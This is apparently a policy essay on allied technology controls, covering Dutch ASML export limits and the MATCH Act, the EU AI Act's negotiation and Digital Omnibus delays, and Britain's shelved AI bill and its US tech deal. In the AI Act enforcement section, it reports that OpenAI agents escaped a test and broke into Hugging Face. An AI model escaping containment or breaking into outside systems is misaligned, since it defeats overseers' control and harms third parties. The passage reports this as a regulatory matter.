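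The Dutch had made the opposite complaint. In December 2022 Wennink told the newspaper *NRC* that ASML had been giving up EUV sales since 2019 and that American firms had benefited. China then accounted for about 15 percent of sales at ASML and 25 percent or more at its American counterparts. Each side could choose figures that made its sacrifice look larger, partly because the companies sell different machines.

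CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that American firms also lose business because Chinese customers now prefer suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. The memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to switch to such suppliers in 2019, before any significant American control applied to the company, and had more than 800 people working on it full time. Unilateral controls make the loss worse because Chinese buyers can turn to suppliers in allied countries.

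### Project Beethoven

The Dutch government was most afraid of losing ASML because of a domestic dispute. In late 2023 the Dutch parliament voted to cut a tax break for skilled foreign workers and to raise taxes on share buybacks. It was also considering limits on university courses taught in English, and an anti-immigration party had just won the general election. About 40 percent of ASML's staff in the Netherlands were foreigners. In January 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not get the people it needed in the Netherlands.

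In March *De Telegraaf* revealed that ministers were working on a secret plan, Project Beethoven, to persuade ASML to expand in the Netherlands instead of abroad. France was reportedly one of the alternatives. On 28 March the government announced about €2.5 billion for housing, transport, the electricity grid and technical education in the region around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. The following month ASML and the city signed a letter of intent for a site with room for 20,000 more employees. The next government dropped the tax on buybacks and reversed most of the cut to the tax break.

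Project Beethoven shows how much a government will pay to keep a company so important to its economy. The complaints were about workers, taxes and crowded infrastructure, so the project isn't evidence that restraint was driving ASML away. Moving would not have freed ASML from export controls either, because its machines would still have contained American parts. It is also hard to know how serious the threat to move was, because ASML depends on suppliers near Eindhoven and a company seeking public money has a strong incentive to say it might go to France. ASML used its political weight again in 2025, when it joined a campaign to delay the EU's AI Act.

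Export controls helped move some production out of the United States. Until 2022, many American rules applied only to goods shipped from American soil, so companies could legally avoid them by shipping from elsewhere. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares the three American toolmakers' sales in China with American exports of chip-making equipment to China. The two were almost equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports. Applied Materials and KLA expanded in Singapore, and Lam built its largest plant in Malaysia. Lower costs may explain part of the shift, but industry sources told CSIS that much of it was originally meant to avoid the controls.

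### Congress tries to force alignment

After years of negotiation over the remaining gaps, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. The sponsors want to stop China from buying tools it cannot make itself and to let American firms compete on equal terms, according to Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

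As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would work in stages:

1. American officials would list the tools that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume. The list would have to include every immersion lithography machine, however old.
2. They would then ask allied suppliers to block sales of these tools to China, and to refuse licences for equipment and servicing at plants that make advanced chips or have ties to certain Chinese companies.
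3. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, Washington would have to apply American controls to that ally's exports itself. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps.
4. Washington could lift the controls once the ally adopted matching ones, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

The law would expire after five years. It would also exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, which matters to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make chips there.

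In theory, this kind of penalty can sustain an agreement, because it applies only to an ally that stays out and ends when that ally joins. But it also repeats what Reagan did in 1982. The Dutch foreign ministry said in November that measures reaching beyond America's borders were "unacceptable between partners". At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

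The Dutch position reflects both principle and economic interest. Ministers talk about the right to set their own export rules, and the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". Up to $9 billion of the company's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Germany also has an economic interest, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers.

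Allies also fear Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already restricted, a rule it later suspended. Partly under pressure from that rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting chip shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico. *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the MATCH Act would expose the Netherlands to more retaliation.

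Dassen argued in October 2026 that tighter limits would only make Chinese competitors build their own machines sooner. China does want its own machines, and in December 2025 it began requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment domestically. But it set the goal of building them years before the allies imposed most of their controls. Its 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Chinese firms still supply only about 1 percent of the country's lithography needs.

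The American government is divided over the MATCH Act. In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law, according to Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The White House opposed it, Semafor reported in August. Support grew in the autumn after reports linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Huang resigned in November but was soon reinstated. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. By then the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to lobby against it, according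 to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Why these allies agreed at all

The small number of suppliers made agreement much easier. Only three governments had to agree, and each knew that a limit would fail if either of the others stayed out. Cheating is also hard to hide, because an EUV machine takes three Boeing 747s to transport and its buyer will need the manufacturer's help for years.

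The early steps also cost little. The Dutch decision in 2019 stopped the sale of one EUV machine worth about $150 million, and other customers wanted as many as ASML could make. Agreement became harder as the proposed limits extended to older machines and servicing, which brought in much more money from China. One would expect this from a government that accepts the security argument but fears losing sales.

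American leverage explains much of the timing. ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, and almost every modern tool contains chips made with American technology. The Dutch acted in 2019 and 2023 after American requests, knowing that Washington could impose its own rules if they refused. Yet the United States exempted them in 2024 instead of using that power in full. Threatening to impose the rules may have been more useful than imposing them, which could have united Europe against Washington as the pipeline ban did.

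The Dutch probably also had their own reasons. Their domestic intelligence service has called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and in 2023 *NRC* reported that a former ASML employee who had stolen company secrets was working for Huawei. The Netherlands also kept its controls in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful AI chips to China. A government that had restricted ASML only to please Washington could have asked for looser rules then.

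## The EU AI Act: member states protect their own AI firms

No EU government can reject or relax the AI Act on its own, whereas the Dutch government could have refused to control ASML's exports and can still relax those controls. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 countries, so a company that moves from Berlin to Lisbon faces the same rules. National courts must follow the regulation, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against a government that ignores it. Close allies should therefore be better able to hold one another to limits on AI in the EU than anywhere else.

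A member state that wants to defect has to either weaken the law before it passes or implement it slowly afterwards and then ask for changes.

### How the draft came to cover AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the government in the chair negotiates on the Council's behalf. Spain held the chair in the second half of 2023.

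Approval in the Council requires at least 15 governments that together represent 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only a fourth government to block the Act.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It would have banned a few, such as social scoring, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. It had no rules for the underlying models, then called foundation models and now called general-purpose AI models in the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces how rules for them entered the draft. Slovenia, chairing the Council in late 2021, left general-purpose AI out unless somebody used it for a purpose the Act covered. France took over in early 2022 and proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech government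 then wanted all the high-risk duties to apply to those systems. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Parliament went further, and its June 2023 version put duties on every foundation model.

### The paper of November 2023

On 24 October 2023 the negotiators came close to agreeing on two tiers of rules for foundation models. Spain's draft of 5 November would have required all developers of these models to document their systems and show that they respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess the risks to society and undergo audits. The upper tier would have applied mostly to American companies.

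Four days later, in a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding duties for foundation models of any size. Parliament's negotiators walked out of the next meeting because the Spanish side no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, who put the Act's chances then at "maybe 0% or 10%".

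In a joint paper, the three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as an alternative (Reuters, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and a new body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add some later if companies broke the code. Fortune (2023) pointed out that under this plan the law could cover ChatGPT but would leave its developer to regulate GPT-4, the model that powered it.

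Officials gave two reasons, one about risk and the other about competition. The paper said that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", and Germany's economy ministry agreed. On competition, Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said the law should cover only the uses of AI if Europe wanted to "play in the top AI league". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, spoke more cautiously of balancing opportunities against risks.

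Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) made the best economic argument against the paper. If the law exempted the makers of models, compliance costs and legal liability would fall on the thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that build on them. Many of those are European, so an exemption meant to help two start-ups could have hurt many more firms. On 28 November, a group of AI experts also warned the German government in a letter that "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure".

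### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Both start-ups had good access to their governments. Three former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and investors soon valued it at €2 billion. Another co-founder, Cédric O, led its lobbying. He was a close ally of President Macron and had been digital minister for most of France's presidency of the Council. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch, and which had recently announced $500 million in funding commitments.

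The companies argued that binding duties would slow them down just as they were starting to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. Mistral and other European start-ups feared the Act would in effect "kill" them, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. But the Act would apply to anyone selling in the EU, so OpenAI would have had the same duties there as Mistral, and the upper tier would at first have burdened OpenAI more. Fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear, which could have justified exempting them but doesn't explain why the three governments also wanted to free the largest American developers from binding rules.

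Those developers were lobbying too. In 2023, 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. The start-ups were useful allies because a European government could defend them without appearing to speak for Google.

The timing suggests that lobbying mattered a great deal in Paris. France proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed, and opposed them in 2023. However, France held the Council presidency when it made the proposal, and the presidency is supposed to seek compromises, so the 2022 text may not have reflected France's own preference. Lobbying explains Italy's position less well, because Italy had no AI company as prominent as Mistral.

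There is also evidence that the three governments were not simply afraid of falling behind America. On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. Ten days later, the three governments hardened their position, even though their main competitor had just imposed a requirement on the same kind of model. Biden's order was milder than the Spanish draft, however, and a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

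### What the December settlement kept

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers but relied on model cards and non-binding codes of practice, and did not mention sanctions. Parliament resisted, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the rules for models at three stages.

| | Spain's draft, 5 November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Final law |
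|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation and proof of respect for copyright | Model cards | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Most powerful models | Registration, risk assessment and audits | Nothing extra | Notification to the Commission, testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Legal force | Binding | Code of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Binding, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

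The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By December 2023, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had passed this threshold, and no European model had. A developer can try to show that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the tier's extra duties, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

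The governments won concessions. Most models have only the basic duties, although Parliament had wanted demanding rules for all of them. The Act dropped compulsory audits and lets companies in the upper tier test their own models. Developers who release a model freely, with its parameters open to all, can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. That exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model this way in September 2023, but it also suited Meta. The Act also kept codes, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they meet their binding duties.

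Macron still objected to the Act. In Toulouse on 11 December, he said that Europe could choose to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors" (Računalniške novice, *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*), but that it would then be regulating things Europeans no longer produced or invented. "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," he added (Brussels Signal, *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says*, 2023). His claim was that the rules would prevent a European industry from growing. But on 2 February 2024 all the member states, including France, approved the text, according to the French law firm Gide (2024).

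### What became of the two firms

Later that month, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The left-wing magazine Jacobin (2024) described this as a blow to the idea that Mistral would lead a European challenge to the big American companies. The deal was also awkward for ministers who had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative.

Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on large general-purpose models in 2024 and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder said having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. The Act's rules for models would not apply for another year, so they probably had little influence on the decision.

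Mistral remained a competitor. In September 2025, a month after those duties began to apply, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company, in a funding round that valued it at €11.7 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the warning that the duties would kill Mistral, though one investment can't show that the rules did Europe no harm.

### The campaign for delay

In September 2024, about a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi blamed Europe's weak growth largely on its failure in new technologies and argued that overlapping digital laws made it harder for young companies to expand. According to the report, nearly 30 percent of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters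 abroad, mostly to the United States. The Act cannot have caused those moves, because they happened before it existed. A year later Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, though he said the first rules had taken effect without much trouble.

Companies sought further concessions in the summer of 2025. Dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, published an open letter demanding a pause in enforcement. Within days, a second letter proposed a two-year delay for both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 European companies that the American investment firm General Catalyst had brought together. BeBeez lists the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the signatories, along with Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause, and the duties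 for models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. Mistral agreed to follow the voluntary code, although its founder had asked for a delay.

The US government was also putting more pressure on Europe. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation. That month President Trump threatened tariffs over EU rules for online platforms and over digital services taxes, which some countries levy on the revenue large online firms earn from their users. In August he threatened further tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries that kept such taxes or rules. In December his trade office named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States in retaliation for European rules. One was Mistral, which France had wanted to protect from European regulation.

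### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. It would delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for the main group of uses. Parliament backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, but preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

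The table gives the main dates, which come from the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and from the original Act.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
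| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

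The regulation's preamble gives the official reasons as late standards and delays in the national authorities meant to supervise companies, which had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The problem was real, because the standards are the technical instructions that tell a company how to prove its system complies. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes "genuine legal uncertainty" without them.

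But the governments caused part of the delay themselves. They had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for supervision, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. A government that disliked the Act could delay it by doing nothing and then say that nobody was ready, but one short of experts would miss the same deadline. The record does not show which was more common.

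Some of the Omnibus's changes will outlast the delay. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI systems from the high-risk group. Rules for AI in machinery move into the EU's machinery law. But the Omnibus also centralized oversight by giving the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over most applications that a developer builds on its own model.

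Opinion had moved a long way by Parliament's final debate in June. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the liberal Renew group and three groups further to the right thought the Omnibus did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

### Duties that apply to models now

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators and the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these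 risks. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) adds that officials prefer to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

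The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, OpenAI agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Asked about the agents on 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

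The break-in also weakens the argument of the 2023 paper. The agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had used them for a high-risk purpose, so a law that covered only applications would have done little to restrain the developer.

These rules will be hard to enforce. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

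### Did fear of losing firms hollow out the law?

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying, concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the big American companies had "successfully captured the policy-making process". This fairly describes what the companies attempted in November 2023, when even the Commission's compromise gave them most of what they wanted, but it describes the final law poorly. The group and its partners also said that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI. This is true in the sense that few models fall in the upper tier, but those models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and the duties on them are binding.

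Those duties also survived the Omnibus, although the companies had asked for a delay. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) warned clients not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. The Commission had finished its code of practice for models in July 2025, but the standards for high-risk uses were still missing. A government that only wanted to fix unworkable details would also have kept the duties for models and delayed the rules for high-risk uses.

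American pressure does not explain well which rules the Omnibus postponed. Washington complained mainly about rules that burden American companies, and the duties for the most powerful models burden them more than almost anyone else. If the Omnibus had been a concession to Trump, it should have weakened those duties first. Instead, it postponed rules that also matter greatly to European manufacturers, banks and employers. American threats may have more effect on enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, that Washington might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests", as it had with EU fines and orders under the platform rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, promised to keep enforcing the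 Act despite American resistance.

The fear of losing firms still had some effect on who carries the burden. Europe has kept strict rules for frontier models, of which it makes very few, and postponed rules that would have cost its own industries money. The Act resembles the controls on chip-making machines in that both mostly restrict others. But missing standards would have produced the same division. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and governments still ask for another delay, missing standards will no longer explain it.

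## Britain's postponed AI bill and the American technology deal

Britain has not introduced an AI bill, whereas the EU passed its AI law before postponing parts of it. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won that July, and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

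Ministers planned to publish a short bill within months. According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), it would have required companies to hand over large models such as ChatGPT for testing by a state body, then called the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute in 2023, and companies were already letting it test some models voluntarily. The government meant the bill to address concerns that AI could become advanced enough to endanger humanity.

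Nearly all the companies concerned were American, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American group. The duty was also light compared with the EU's rules for models, since The Guardian's sources mentioned no limit on training and no power to block a release. Britain would therefore have given up very little AI development. Its main risk was that American companies would resent the law and build their data centres elsewhere.

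### Why ministers held the bill back

In December 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, appeared to tell a parliamentary committee that the AI bill was at an advanced stage. Two months later the science minister, Patrick Vallance, said in Parliament that there was no bill for the time being. On 24 February 2025 The Guardian, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers had originally aimed to publish the bill by Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer. One source said that a version had existed for months but its future was uncertain because of President Trump's election, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

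That source gave two motives, and other accounts emphasised one of them. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described the delay as an attempt to please that administration, and Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the media had linked Britain's change of course to avoiding tariffs. TechRepublic relied on The Guardian's anonymous sources, so it is not independent evidence. The government's public statement gave neither motive, saying that ministers were still refining their proposals and would hold a consultation.

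Trump had campaigned on broad tariffs but did not announce them until April 2025, so ministers may have been reacting to a threat they expected. They were also courting American companies. Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington, had reportedly drafted plans to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A compulsory testing law would have been awkward for Mandelson's plans even without the threat of tariffs.

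In the same month, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and free speech alone. The institute kept its work on the dangerous abilities of powerful models, which the bill was meant to address, although Computing's *IT Essentials* described the change as a move away from safety. The new name suited Washington, which removed "safety" from its own institute's title four months later. Ministers kept the testing and gave up only the plan to make it compulsory, so they had probably not stopped believing in the danger.

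### What the two governments signed at Chequers

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. On AI, the two governments said they intended to:

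- run joint research programmes in fields such as medicine and fusion energy, and share computing power for them
- promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models
- advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks"
- have their two AI institutes work together on measuring what advanced models can do, and exchange staff

Nothing in the technology deal forbids a British AI law. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) pointed out that the memorandum does not commit either government to change its laws in any specific way. The term "pro-innovation" is vague enough that a British minister could have used it to describe a law on AI testing, though American officials might well have objected.

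The investment pledges attracted more attention than the memorandum's text. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that American companies including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave promised a combined £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure. TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* puts Microsoft's pledge at £22 billion and Google's at £5 billion, together almost nine-tenths of the total. The companies made these pledges themselves, and the memorandum did not include them.

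The memorandum's most important condition, near the end of the text, is that it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement the two countries had outlined in May 2025. Cooperation on AI therefore depended on negotiations about steel, beef and tariffs.

### The American complaint about digital taxes and rules

By then the United States had a formal policy on how other countries treat its technology companies. On 21 February 2025 Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). It argues that America's digital economy is larger than the whole economy of Australia, Canada or most EU members, and that foreign governments have been exploiting this success instead of building up their own economies. It accuses them of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over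 American companies and appropriating their revenues, in a passage reproduced by RegFollower, a tax news service.

Under the memorandum, officials were to renew investigations of digital services taxes under Section 301 of American trade law, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, they were also to assess whether foreign taxes discriminate against American companies, examine whether British or EU policies encourage those companies to undermine free speech, and give businesses a way to report harmful foreign practices.

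Since April 2020, Britain's digital services tax has taken 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Only groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users pay it. The tax raises about £800 million a year.

The American complaint has some substance. The tax applies regardless of nationality, but American companies dominate the three kinds of business it covers, and the thresholds exempt most smaller British competitors. It is also charged on revenue rather than profit, so a company that makes 20 pence of profit on each pound of revenue would lose about a tenth of that profit, on top of any ordinary corporation tax. President Biden's trade office also objected to the British tax, announcing tariffs over it in 2021 and suspending them while the two sides negotiated.

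The British government answered, in a passage Kirkwood quotes, that there was "a misalignment between the place where profits are taxed" and the place where companies create value. A social network can earn large sums from people in Britain and declare most of its profit elsewhere. A Chinese or British group of the same size would pay the same rate. So the tax can be neutrally worded, have a reasonable purpose, and still fall mainly on one country's companies.

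A tax on search engines does not limit AI development, but it affects the AI bill because Britain has to bargain with Washington over both trade and technology. A new law covering American AI companies would give Washington another grievance.

### Three months later, a suspension

British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that Washington had stopped implementing the deal, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* notes that he cited a condition in the memorandum, so the Americans were using a right that Britain had accepted in September.

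Accounts of the American grievances differ. The New York Times, which broke the story, named online safety rules, the digital tax and food safety restrictions. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) emphasised rules on food and industrial goods. The table shows the three British policies the Times named, with details from Reuters, Kirkwood and the trade publication TechInformed.

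| British policy | What it does | What Britain has offered |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Takes 2 percent of large online firms' revenue from British users | Nothing in 2025; talks about the tax in August 2026 |
| Online Safety Act | Makes platforms deal with illegal content, under a regulator that gained enforcement powers in March 2025 | No reported concession |
| Food standards | Restrict what food can be sold in Britain, including imports | More access for American beef in May 2025, under existing standards |

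AI legislation was not among these grievances, and there was no bill for Washington to object to. The suspension is therefore not evidence that the United States punishes allies for AI safety laws, but it does show that postponing the bill had not earned Britain much goodwill. Ministers responded that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax.

Talks partly resumed in February 2026, centring on civil nuclear power and fusion (Miller, 2026, *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume*). Kirkwood found in October that discussions of the digital tax and online safety were still stalled. In June Kyle, by then business secretary, had suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar technology partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

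### OpenAI's data centre

OpenAI's Stargate UK, which the company put on hold on 9 April 2026, was the best-known pledge to fall through. The headline of The Guardian's *OpenAI Shelves Landmark £31bn UK Investment Package* (2026) makes the loss look much larger than it was, because £31 billion was the total pledged by all the companies. OpenAI had promised to "explore the offtake" of 8,000 Nvidia chips from the British firm Nscale, meaning it would consider buying or renting them. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would have more than ten times as many chips.

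OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Britain had no AI safety law, so this statement doesn't show that safety regulation drives investment away. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* both identify the regulatory problem as copyright. Ministers had been considering whether to let AI companies train models on creative work without permission, and musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John had campaigned against the idea.

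Energy was probably a bigger obstacle. British industrial electricity prices were the highest in Europe even before the war with Iran raised energy costs. OpenAI also had reason to cut spending because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, which advises on data centres, told The Guardian that the government had not committed to buying enough computing power and that Nscale was struggling to find expertise and equipment.

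The Guardian had reported a month earlier that many of the pledges were "phantom investments". Nscale was supposed to open a supercomputer in Essex in 2026, but in March the site was still a scaffolding yard. Kirkwood writes of abandoned pledges in the plural but gives only OpenAI's as an example. The much larger sums from Microsoft and Google matter more to Britain, and a delay at OpenAI is weak evidence about them.

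Britain held back its testing law and lost this project anyway. Cheaper electricity would have done more to keep it. But the law might still have done harm, because nobody knows whether Microsoft would have pledged £22 billion if Parliament had passed it.

### Burnham and the 100 percent tariff

In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital tax, the campaigner Lacey (2026) writes in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*. In late June he extended the threat to any country that taxed American technology companies in this way and set the tariff at 100 percent (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). Business groups warned that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*), which would make a tax that raises £800 million a year hard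 to defend.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, had suggested that he would enforce regulation more strongly and abandon Starmer's "tech boosterism". But days before he took office, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Britain had also been reminded of its dependence on American technology in June, when it asked for an exemption from the American ban on foreign access to two AI models.

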